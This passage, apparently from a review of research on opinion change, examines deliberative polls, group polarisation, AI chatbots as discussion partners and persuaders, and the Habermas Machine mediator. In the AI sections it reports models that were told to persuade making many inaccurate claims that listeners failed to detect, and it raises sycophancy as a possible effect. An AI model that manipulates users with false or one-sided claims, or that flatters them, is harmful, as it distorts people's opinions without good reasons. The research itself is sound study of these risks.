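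The Edmonton panel's new opinions may have lasted because people around the panellists happened to share them, not because the panellists had reasoned especially well. Boulianne and colleagues note that deliberation had made panellists less enthusiastic about two policies, and that the public was less enthusiastic too. Going home would therefore have reinforced the change, whereas participants in other events may have gone home to people who disagreed with their new opinions.

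Better data could distinguish between the explanations. To test for forgetting, researchers could send a one-page reminder of the arguments on both sides to a random half of the participants and a random half of the controls just before the follow-up survey. If the reminder moved participants back towards the opinions they held at the end of the event, and didn't move the controls in the same way, forgetting would be the likely cause.

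Social pressure at the event should wear off quickly, so a confidential survey a few days later would help detect it. To measure pressure at home, researchers could survey participants' partners or close friends before the event, then see whether participants later move towards those people's opinions or back towards their own original ones. They could also invite some participants, chosen at random, to bring a partner who would deliberate too. If those participants kept more of their new opinions than people who came alone, this would suggest that pressure at home matters, although couples might also help each other remember the deliberation.

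A control group can't rule out new events as the cause of a reversal in opinion, because people who have studied a subject may react differently to the same news. Researchers could test for this by having a new random sample deliberate on the date of the follow-up survey, using the same procedure and a briefing updated for recent events. Suppose the first sample moved towards more liberal immigration policies but had gone most of the way back ten months later. If the second sample also ended up favouring the more liberal policies, new events would not explain the reversal. If it ended up with the views the first sample held at follow-up, the events had probably changed what well-briefed people would conclude.

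## Experiments on group composition and information

Follow-up surveys can show that people changed their minds back, but not what changed their minds originally. A deliberative poll gives participants a booklet, a moderator, a panel of experts and a dozen strangers to talk to. To find out which of these matters, researchers have to vary one while holding the others constant, or trace who said what to whom. The organiser chooses all four, so these studies also show how far an organiser could determine the result.

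### Groups of like-minded people

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied deliberation among people who largely agree with each other. They asked 63 Colorado citizens to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, in groups drawn either from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, or from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. This is *group polarisation*, in which a group's average view moves further in the direction it already leaned.

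In a working-paper version of the study, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that opinions within the groups became more alike, while the two cities moved further apart. Suppose three people from Boulder start at 6, 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and three from Colorado Springs start at 2, 3 and 4. If each group settles on the view of its most extreme member, the members of each group agree, but the average gap between the cities grows from 4 points to 6. An organiser who reported only the agreement within each group could call this a consensus.

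The Colorado groups were all like-minded, so we can't tell how people from the same cities would have reacted to mixed company. In 2012, researchers in Finland compared like-minded and mixed groups under the usual conditions of a mini-public, with a balanced briefing, trained moderators and written rules about respect and giving reasons. They measured attitudes to immigration among people around the city of Turku on a scale from 0 to 14, with higher scores more favourable, and left out people near the middle. They randomly assigned volunteers from each side to like-minded groups, to mixed groups of four opponents and four supporters, or to a control group that only answered surveys. In the end, 207 people deliberated for just over three hours.

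Opponents of immigration in mixed groups became more favourable to it, moving from 4.33 to 6.12. Opponents in like-minded groups started at 5.05 and also moved in favour, by 0.67, which is the opposite of what happened in Colorado. Supporters in mixed groups did not change significantly, while those in like-minded groups became slightly more favourable.

This looks like good evidence that briefing and moderation can prevent polarisation even among people who agree. It is weaker once we take the control group into account. Opponents in the control group became 0.49 points more favourable without meeting anybody, so the day itself moved like-minded opponents by only about

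0.67 − 0.49 = 0.18 points,

compared with 1.79 − 0.49 = 1.30 points for opponents in mixed groups. Supporters in the control group moved 0.51 points towards the middle. The like-minded supporters moved away from the middle when they would probably have drifted towards it, so they polarised more than their raw scores suggest. The procedures may have stopped opponents from becoming more extreme, but they did not stop supporters.

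Group composition therefore mattered a good deal for the opponents. By chance, the mixed groups had the firmer opponents, who had more room to move, but this explains only part of the difference. Among opponents who began below 5, those in mixed groups moved by just over 2 points and those in like-minded groups by just over 1.2. Three weeks later, the opponents in like-minded groups had moved further, to 6.15, about where those in mixed groups had finished. Perhaps they needed longer to reach the same view, but the controls did not answer the later survey, so some of this further movement may have been drift.

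It is hard to predict who will move in which direction. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, analysed the Finnish data and found that people whose opinions became more extreme did not differ in socioeconomic, cognitive or emotional profile from those whose opinions became more moderate. They also object to treating moderation as a good outcome of deliberation and polarisation as a suspicious one. That seems right, since a person may become more extreme because she has heard a good argument.

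The wider literature is also mixed. According to Goyal and colleagues, a 2023 review by Caluwaerts and others of eighty papers found that about as many reported rising polarisation as falling polarisation. But a count of papers gives a study of 63 people as much weight as a study of 6,000. The papers may also measure different things, since Goyal and colleagues cite a list of nine definitions of polarisation. In studies without a control group, ordinary drift towards the middle will tend to look like an effect of deliberation. An even split therefore doesn't mean that a given discussion is equally likely to raise or lower polarisation.

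Goyal and colleagues think the direction depends on the issue, the arguments people raise and the spread of opinion at the start. The Colorado and Finland studies suggest it also depends on who is in the group, and perhaps on the procedure. But they differ in country and subject as well as procedure, so comparing them can't show what effect the moderators had.

### Why like-minded groups polarise

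One explanation of group polarisation is a *skewed pool of arguments*. Suppose there are six good arguments for a bypass and six against. Five supporters meet, each knowing three of the arguments for it, and all knowing the same one against. Between them they may know all six arguments for the bypass, so after the discussion each may know six for and one against. Given what she has heard, each then has good reason to support the bypass more strongly, even though nobody has pressured her.

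The other explanation is *social comparison*, in which people adjust their opinions in response to what others think. Neblo describes the simplest case, where a minority conforms to the majority. If four people start at 8 and one at 3, the group's average is 7, and it rises to 8 if the fifth person joins the others, even if nobody makes an argument. Some people may also want to stand out. Someone who considers herself unusually keen on the bypass might move from 8 to 9 when she finds that everybody else is at 8.

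The two explanations have different implications for manipulability. Social comparison gives people no good reason to change their minds. A skewed pool of arguments does give them reasons, but an organiser who chose the members could predict which reasons they would hear, much as if the organiser had written a one-sided booklet.

Both explanations predict the Colorado result, but not the Finnish one, in which like-minded opponents of immigration presumably heard mostly arguments against it and still did not become more hostile to it. The briefing had not supplied the opposing case, because it left out controversial subjects such as crime. Social comparison may have been weak, since participants were strangers and nobody told them that they had been grouped by opinion. They may also have felt that favourable answers were more respectable, although the surveys were anonymous and their opinions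 kept moving after they went home. To separate the explanations, researchers could tell some people what others think without giving their arguments, and give other people the arguments without saying who holds which view.

Arguments can also pull a group in one direction even when its members weren't selected for their views. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 members. The juries systematically awarded higher damages than their median juror had favoured before the discussion. They propose that this happens because arguments for higher awards are more persuasive than arguments for lower ones.

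The same three researchers found that when jurors rated how severe the punishment should be instead of naming a sum, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. The form of the answer therefore changed the effect of discussion, just as asking for a price instead of a choice changed people's preferences between gambles. Discussion also made the dollar awards more erratic, although we might have expected jurors' errors to cancel out. Having to reach a verdict may strengthen these effects. In deliberative polls, where groups don't have to decide anything, group averages moved towards the nearer extreme slightly less than half the time.

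### What the sessions add to the booklet

Participants in a deliberative poll may start to change their minds at home, after reading the booklet or arguing with their families. In the New Haven experiment by Farrar and colleagues, everyone received the same booklet, but in the first session half the groups discussed only revenue sharing and the other half only the airport. If, by the end of that session, the groups that discussed revenue sharing had changed their views on it more than the others, the session was probably responsible.

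One index compared support for voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing with support for leaving each town in control of its own taxes. It ran from −1 to 1, and higher scores meant stronger relative support for sharing.

| Change in support for sharing | Groups that began with revenue sharing | Groups that began with the airport |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of the first session | +0.313 | −0.012 |
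| From then until the end of the weekend | +0.090 | +0.318 |
| Total | +0.403 | +0.306 |

(One sentence in the paper gives the first two figures the wrong way round, but the surrounding text makes it clear which groups they belong to.)

The booklet and conversations at home seem to have changed almost nothing without a session on the subject. Each half then moved by about 0.3 when it discussed revenue sharing. The total changes were similar, so the order of the issues doesn't appear to have decided the outcome, though it may have affected how much people learned. The groups that began with revenue sharing improved by 40 percentage points on the factual questions about it by the end of the first session, while the others gained only 25 points over the whole weekend. However, there were only two of these questions.

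On the airport, by contrast, the groups that had discussed it had moved 0.168 towards ending passenger flights after the first session, compared with 0.085 for the groups that hadn't. That difference was not statistically significant, and neither half of the groups changed much afterwards. Local newspapers had covered the airport heavily, and most of the change probably happened before anybody arrived.

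The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of discussion and information, because each session included both small-group discussion and questions to a panel of experts. Farrar and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that even having to agree on questions for the panel might affect people's preferences. Separating the two effects would require some participants to hear the same experts without joining the discussions.

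Neblo's study suggests that discussion may do little to change opinions when people lack information. In 1995 he had 270 students discuss three policies in groups of five, without moderators, and asked for their opinions about five weeks before and five weeks after. On affirmative action, only 51% gave the same answer both times. On whether to replace progressive taxation with a flat tax, 78% did, and there was no significant movement in either direction. In the recordings, many students said they didn't know enough to decide, and more than a third of the groups confused a flat tax with a simpler one.

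It is less clear whether people change their opinions *because* they learn facts. In New Haven, the groups that learned most about revenue sharing also changed their views on it most. In the Finnish experiment on immigration, the share of correct answers rose from 43% to 63%. Like-minded and mixed groups learned similar amounts, but their opinions moved quite differently, and participants who learned more did not generally change their opinions more. Familiarity with the topic may explain some of the difference between the two experiments. A few facts can matter a lot to someone who has never thought about revenue sharing, whereas most people already have a view on immigration. A short quiz may also miss whatever changed a person's mind.

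### Who persuades whom

Surveys alone have not explained these changes well. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, analysed Europolis, a three-day deliberative poll held near Brussels in 2009. Compared with a control group, its 348 participants became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the European Union, although the Union itself was not one of the two subjects they had come to discuss. He tested five explanations:

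- The people who came were unusually ready to change their minds.
- They gained political knowledge.
- The discussions were of high quality.
- They gave in to social pressure in their small groups.
- Other people at the event, such as the experts and politicians, influenced them.

None of these explanations was satisfactory across all the subjects. That could be because opinions change for many reasons, as Sanders concludes. But his measures could also have been too rough to detect a real effect, since most relied on participants' own reports. For example, he measured the quality of a discussion by averaging the ratings of the about 25 people in the room. According to Goyal and colleagues, Gerber and others analysed what people said in 13 small-group discussions from Europolis and found that statements backed by reasons produced more opinion change.

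Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, used transcripts to map who spoke to whom in an online deliberative poll from January 2004. Its 264 participants, in 15 groups, could hear but not see one another. Software and human coders identified 2,332 statements about the issues, noted whether each was addressed to a particular person, and rated how well the speaker justified it. About 75% of the 821 statements addressed to a particular person had at least a reasonable justification, compared with 41% of statements to the whole group.

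These direct exchanges predicted changes of opinion. On all four issues tested, each justified statement a participant received from a more liberal group member was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Statements from more conservative members were associated with shifts of 0.06 to 0.10 points in the conservative direction on three of the issues. Gains in knowledge had no significant effect on opinion on any issue. About a quarter of participants became more extreme on a typical issue, but they were not the same people each time.

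These figures may exaggerate how persuasive people were. A participant who starts at the most conservative end of the scale can't hear from anyone more conservative and can only move in the liberal direction. So hearing from more liberal people and becoming more liberal would tend to go together even if participants ignored what they heard. Westwood's model for these four issues includes each person's party and how far they started from their group's median, but not whether they started on the liberal or conservative side of it. People may also choose to address those who already seem to be wavering.

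Goyal and colleagues studied a larger set of transcripts, from a 2021 event in which 617 people from US colleges and universities discussed eight proposals, including a wealth tax and a national popular vote for president. They had language models code 6,232 statements in three ways:

1. *Expressed support*, from 0 for opposing the proposal to 2 for supporting it.
2. *Justification*, from 1 to 5, for whether the speaker gave examples or anecdotes.
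3. *Novelty*, from 1 to 5, for whether the statement introduced new ideas.

They then averaged the scores for each proposal in each room, giving 460 room-proposal pairs, and compared these averages with the change in the room's average opinion. They controlled for the room's initial opinion, the proposal and the number of statements.

In rooms where statements were one point more supportive of a proposal, opinions moved 1.60 points further in its favour on a scale from 0 to 10. One point of support is a large difference, the distance from neutral to supportive. In rooms that scored one point above average for justification, the same difference in support went with a larger shift, of about 2.07 points. On average, 28% of the people in a room said nothing about a given proposal, and their opinions also moved with the discussion, by 1.19 points for each point of support.

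Novelty had no detectable effect on the link, but the estimate is imprecise. Each additional point of novelty changed the strength of the link by an estimated −0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.69 to 0.45. The upper end is just below the estimate of 0.47 for justification, so the study can barely rule out that novelty matters as much. Telling moderators to ask for reasons instead of new ideas would therefore be premature.

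A high justification score also doesn't mean that the argument was good. A moving story about a neighbour's tax bill would count, even if that neighbour was untypical. Support was sometimes hard to rate. When four graduate students rated 40 of the statements for support, all four agreed on only 15. The language model did about as well as the students or slightly better, and random mistakes in its ratings would normally make the links look weaker.

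All these links are correlations, because nobody randomly assigned some rooms to hear more supportive statements than others. If the booklet had already persuaded several people in a room to support a wealth tax, they would probably speak in favour of it and give it a higher score at the end, even though the discussion hadn't changed their minds. The results for silent participants help, since their own words can't have affected the room's score. But the booklet may have persuaded them too, or they may have followed the majority without weighing its reasons. The event also had no control group.

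Better tests are possible because the software assigned people to rooms at random. Researchers could check whether a person's opinion moves towards the opinions others in the room held before the event. Given the random assignment, a clear pattern would show that the other people in a room affect a person's opinion, though not how. To test the effect of reasons, researchers could have the automated moderator ask speakers for their reasons in only some rooms, chosen at random.

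### When a change of mind counts as an improvement

Neblo argues that changes of opinion count as improvements only if they come mainly from the processes that make deliberation an attractive ideal, such as people understanding one another's reasons. Deliberation wastes time and money if opinions change for morally unimportant reasons, and it may worsen inequality if they change through conformity or social power.

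Neblo looked for signs of the right processes in his own study. Before the discussions, 113 of the 270 students said affirmative action was always illegitimate. Five weeks afterwards, 68 did. The number who accepted race and gender as one consideration, as long as merit came first, rose from 41 to 92. In the recordings, opponents usually began by attacking quotas. Others replied that most of the options didn't involve quotas, and the opponents then had little more to say.

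The students seem to have changed their answers for a reason, but the reason partly concerned the questionnaire. Some may have discovered that they had misread the options, not that they had been wrong about affirmative action. Even so, their second answers are a better guide to what they thought. Whoever writes the options can also greatly affect the result, since a list that included quotas in every form of affirmative action might have produced no change.

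He also expected people to rely less on their ideology after discussion, because they would ask what the group should do and not just what they wanted. On affirmative action, ideology strongly predicted opinions before the discussions but did not significantly predict them afterwards. More erratic answers would also weaken this link. However, political knowledge predicted opinions about as well after the discussions as before, which would be surprising if the students' answers had just become more random.

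The students lived together, so Neblo could ask whom each of them liked, trusted and respected. According to Goyal and colleagues, he found that influence depended on respect, not on friendship or familiarity. This could be good or bad, since a student might listen more carefully to someone she respects and be convinced, or she might copy his opinion without listening. Neblo proposed to tell these apart by the quality of the discussion. If respect makes students listen more carefully, it should matter only when the group has a serious discussion, whereas copying requires only that students know each other's views.

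A defender of deliberation can reply that this standard is too strict. Ordinary opinions also come from conformity, one-sided conversation and deference to prominent people, so deliberated opinions only need to come from a better process. This reply is persuasive for a mixed group with a competent moderator, but less so for groups like those in Colorado, where the organiser reproduced the one-sided conversation people already have at home.

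Even the right process can produce different results. If one group of residents hears six good arguments for a bypass and another hears six good arguments against it, everyone may listen carefully and change her mind for good reasons, and the groups will still end up further apart. Each resident's new opinion would be better supported than her old one, but it would still depend on which group the organiser had put her in.

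## Opinion change in conversations with AI systems

In a discussion group, a person's new opinion can depend on who else is taking part. Someone who talks an issue through with an AI chatbot has only one partner, and the chatbot may be having much the same conversation with thousands of other people. This removes the effect of who happens to be in the group, but whoever trains or instructs the model can influence all those conversations at once.

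### Chatbots as discussion partners

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging chatbots' influence on opinion against that of deliberative polls. People disagree about which way a chatbot should move public opinion, but they might agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to move it. If conversations with a chatbot shift opinions much as a poll did, that is some reason to think the chatbot's influence is acceptable.

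The study used 65 proposals from four American polls, including America in One Room and the US part of the 2023 Meta forum, and recruited 4,088 US participants online. Each participant rated the proposals for one of 12 topics on a scale from 0 to 10, talked to one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, were not instructed to persuade anyone.

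About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views. The average shift on each proposal after these conversations correlated with its shift in the original poll. The correlation was statistically significant both for the proposals on US politics (p = 0.02) and for those on how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01), which make up more than half of the 65. The control group showed no significant correlation for either set (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so the shifts probably came from discussing the topic and not just from using a chatbot or answering twice.

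The control result is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Each of the 12 topics had about 340 participants, only about 85 of them controls, so the controls' average shifts were noisier, which would make a real correlation harder to detect.

The conversations did not bring people closer together. In the original polls, the standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 points. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the others, but the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused the rise. The gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 in the polls and hardly changed in the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). Deliberation may not have caused all of the convergence in the polls, since people in the Meta forums who only answered the surveys also converged.

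### Matching shifts and matching reasons

Two processes can have strongly correlated effects on opinion and still move it in opposite directions. If polls moved support for four proposals by −2, −1, 0 and +1 points, and chatbot conversations moved it by +0.1, +0.2, +0.3 and +0.4, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the chatbot raised support for all four proposals and the polls lowered it for two. To show that a chatbot and a poll move people in the same direction, researchers also need to compare the signs of the shifts.

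Even shifts that match exactly could have different causes. Democrats at America in One Room turned against the savings bond for newborns, apparently after they learned what it would cost. A chatbot could lower support for the bond by giving the same figure, by inventing a higher one, or by sounding sceptical whenever the user mentioned the bond. All three methods would get the same score on the benchmark, but only the first would give people a good reason to change their minds.

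The lack of convergence suggests that one-on-one conversations with a chatbot may work differently from deliberative polls, where people have to answer opponents. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, may have cancelled out some of the depolarising effect of discussion. They did not test this, and one of their results counts against it. The average shifts still correlated with those in the polls when they looked separately at each party and at people with different initial opinions.

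Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the benchmark, and accept that a chatbot might sometimes do better than a poll, for instance by providing information that the poll's participants never heard. Experts still have to choose what goes into a poll's briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. Old polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed. All the data come from Americans, and there was no later survey to show whether the changes in opinion lasted.

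### Chatbots instructed to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed models to argue for a particular position, whereas the models in DeliberationBench were only discussion partners. Across three experiments covering 707 political issues, nearly 77,000 UK adults rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

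The average effect was 9.4 points compared with a control group. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because its developer had trained them differently after the initial training on text. By comparison, the fitted trend predicted a gain of 1.6 points from using ten times as much computing power. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

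GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when people read a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

Models told to focus on facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out people's experiences sympathetically, were less persuasive than those given only the general instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

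Persuasive models were often less accurate. Automated checks rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but when the newer version of GPT-4o concentrated on information, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Another method used a *reward model*, a second model that predicted which of several possible replies would be most persuasive. On openly available models, this method added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

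However, the false claims don't seem to have been what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people more. A likelier explanation is that models that produce more claims also make more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points. Conversations of this kind contained 22.1 claims on average, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in an average conversation. That is roughly

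22.1 × 0.297 ≈ 6.6 inaccurate claims, against 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9.

The listener therefore hears over three times as many accurate claims and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

### Competing with human experts

Later experiments compared models with human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited as persuaders ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or a model. Persuaders argued for one of ten positions on UK policy, which the debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them best.

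| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters received eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. Of the people who began opposed to a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

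These effects are hard to compare with the result from DeliberationBench, although they look similar in size. DeliberationBench participants changed their ratings of the political proposals by an average of 0.94 points out of 10. That average counts changes in either direction, including those of people who answered less carefully the second time. The effects in the table measure the shift towards the persuader's position, minus the change in a control group.

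The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write at about the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Length, speed and number of claims all changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

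In a final experiment, people were asked to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for years.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded within a year. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy replied, typically ten months after their conversation. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or about 3% to 26% of the original effect. People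 who had talked to the AI about the charity were no longer more generous when they received a new bonus.

The policy opinions of participants in America in One Room had also largely reverted after ten months. But a campaign can talk to voters the day before an election, before any effect has had time to fade, and people who use chatbots every day may hear the same arguments many times. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

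### Informing or manipulating

These results could be reassuring, because the models were most persuasive when they gave people facts instead of telling stories or appealing to their values. A deliberative poll is also supposed to provide facts, and learning them can be a good reason to change one's mind.

Whether the models gave people good reasons depends partly on why making many claims is persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues give several possible explanations. Each claim might add some weight, or a long list might be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular listener. In both cases people could be responding to reasons. But they might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, in which case a list of weak claims would be as persuasive as an equally long list of good ones.

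The evidence on accuracy is worrying. In the 2026 experiments, the number of claims each type of persuader made predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' ratings of how far their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' sense of having learned a lot.

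These correlations across conversations suggest that listeners did little to guard against false claims, though they don't show that replacing a true claim with a false one would be just as persuasive. An organiser who used such a model could change listeners' opinions a lot with claims that gave them no good reason to change their minds.

Even if every claim were true, the model would still have argued for a position that somebody else chose. Its listener would be in much the same situation as a member of a like-minded group, who may hear good reasons but mostly for one side. If the model could have moved her just as far the other way, also with true claims, then whoever chose its side decided her opinion.

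Researchers could randomly assign a model to argue for or against the same proposal, using only claims that fact-checkers had approved. The gap in opinion between the two groups of listeners would show how much power comes from choosing the model's side. Each listener could then talk to a model that argued the opposite case. If the gap closed, a second conversation would be a good safeguard. If people stayed closer to the side they heard first, their opinions would be path dependent even though every claim had passed fact-checking.

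### The Habermas Machine

A model can also be a go-between for people who disagree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) introduced the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It drafts a statement that a small group of people should be able to accept, without those people talking to one another. On a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure is:

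1. Each person writes a short paragraph giving her opinion and her reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what she wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the most successful drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and then write criticisms of the winner.
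6. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes. Its result depends on how the system combines the rankings, and the designers have to choose a rule. Suppose three people would rate two drafts as follows, out of 10:

| | Ivo | Mara | Tess | Total | Lowest rating |
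|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Draft B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 |

A system that maximises the total rating picks A, while one that maximises the lowest rating picks B. An earlier version of the technology used both kinds of rule. Adding up ratings also rewards exaggeration. If Tess claimed to rate A at 0 and B at 10, B would win by 22 to 18. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, so a person can't gain by overstating how strongly she feels. Here A would win, because two of the three people prefer it.

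The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the AI's statements to those by human mediators in 56% of cases. The AI also took seconds, while a human needed several minutes. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* reports that groups became less divided after AI mediation, but not after simply sharing opinions with others.

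### Problems with AI mediation

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by several of the system's creators, reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after criticism gave minorities more than their proportional weight. The extra weight might be a fault or a useful protection, but participants who don't know about it can't judge how well a statement represents the group.

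The predicted rankings are another possible source of bias. If the second model is worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, the drafts it selects will suit them less well. These participants can still vote against a draft, but they can't vote for one that the system never showed them. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the model's predictions.

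The system also assumes that people describe their opinions honestly. Rankings prevent Tess from exaggerating a score, but she could write a paragraph more extreme than her actual opinion, hoping to pull the statement in her direction. Nobody knows how well this would work or how often people would try it when a real decision was at stake, which was not the case in the experiments.

Tessler and colleagues imagine using the system with larger groups. A thousand residents could form 100 groups of ten. The system would combine the groups' statements in sets of ten, then combine the resulting statements again, and people could check the statements at every stage. But seeking broad approval from a large and varied population might produce bland statements with little content.

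Participants who are kept apart may write more frankly because nobody in the group can judge them, and in surveys they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But they also have less chance to develop trust or empathy, which may matter when they later have to put an agreement into practice. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the 2024 experiments, likewise argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

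### Accepting a statement without changing one's mind

The machine's creators say its aim is to find *common ground*, by which they mean things that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. High approval for a statement is therefore poor evidence that people's preferences have converged.

Suppose one person rates a proposal to lower the voting age 2 out of 10 and another rates it 8. The system then shows them the statement, "Any change to the voting age should come with better teaching about politics in schools." Both approve of the statement warmly, but when they rate the proposal again, their ratings are still 2 and 8.

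That statement doesn't settle whether to lower the voting age, but it may still be useful because a council could act on the part about schools. Two people may also move closer on a proposal and still reject a badly written statement about it. Researchers therefore have to measure approval of the statement separately from opinions on the original question.

The 2024 experiments did both, and participants' opinions also moved. In a demographically representative UK sample, separate groups shifted in the same direction on some topics, which suggests that the result did not depend entirely on who was in each group. But all the groups had the same mediator, so the experiment can't show whether a different model, or a different rule for combining rankings, would have moved them the same way. Tessler and colleagues report no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and changes in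 participants' beliefs. This is encouraging, but it depends on a good measure of bias.

### Using AI to reflect before a discussion

Another approach leaves the discussion to people and uses AI only to prepare them for it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a neutral briefing on one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid, live facial recognition by the police, or ending federal funding for public broadcasters. They then prepared for seven minutes in one of three ways and discussed the policy by text for ten minutes with others who had prepared the same way.

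Some participants watched an unrelated video. Others wrote answers to questions about what they believed, what they knew or assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The rest discussed the same questions with a chatbot, which had instructions to stay neutral, reply in two or three sentences and not try to change anyone's mind.

| | Video | Written reflection | AI-guided reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
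| Groups | 131 | 132 | 128 |
| People who changed their rating before the discussion | 17.4% | 23.0% | 30.1% |
| Average change before the discussion | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Average change over the whole experiment | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Fall in the distance between a group's extremes during the discussion | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

(The changes are in points on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average changes ignore direction.)

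The last row suggests that AI-guided reflection helped groups converge, but the evidence is weak. Li and colleagues show that the distance fell significantly in each condition, but not that it fell significantly more in one than in another. The figures also start after the reflection. By then, people who had reflected in writing held more extreme opinions than people who had watched the video, so they may have had more room to move towards the middle. Measuring the distance from the start would avoid this, but groups chosen for their initial disagreement would then tend to look closer together later just by chance.

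There is better evidence that the chatbot improved the discussions. An automated index measured how well people justified their views, dealt with counterarguments and looked for agreement. Groups with AI-guided reflection scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video, and the benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. But the same language model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so people might have picked up a way of writing that it happens to rate highly. Li and colleagues did compare the model's scores with another model's and with human judgements of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

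The chatbot seems mainly to have affected when people reconsidered. Those who used it changed their opinions more before the discussion and less during it, and the total change was about the same in all three conditions. Some of the early changes also reversed. People with AI-guided reflection moved by an average of 0.42 points before the discussion and 0.55 during it, but their total change averaged 0.73, less than the 0.97 it would have been if everyone had kept moving in the same direction.

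The direction of change did not differ between the conditions either. On average, people became less favourable to facial recognition and to Medicaid work requirements by about a third of a point each, and their views on public broadcasting barely changed. This suggests that the chatbot did not steer opinion, and that seven extra minutes of reflection did not change the views people ended up with. However, the test covers only three policies and one carefully instructed model, and a chatbot with different instructions could ask equally polite questions that all favoured one side.

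## Predicting informed preferences with statistics and simulation

Researchers who run deliberative polls or chatbot experiments give people information and then measure their preferences. This is slow and expensive, and most of the public never takes part. Other researchers therefore try to predict informed preferences without informing anyone. Their methods are the nearest practical counterpart to the extrapolation in coherent extrapolated volition, although they rely on survey answers rather than a detailed model of anyone's mind.

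### Predicting opinion from knowledge

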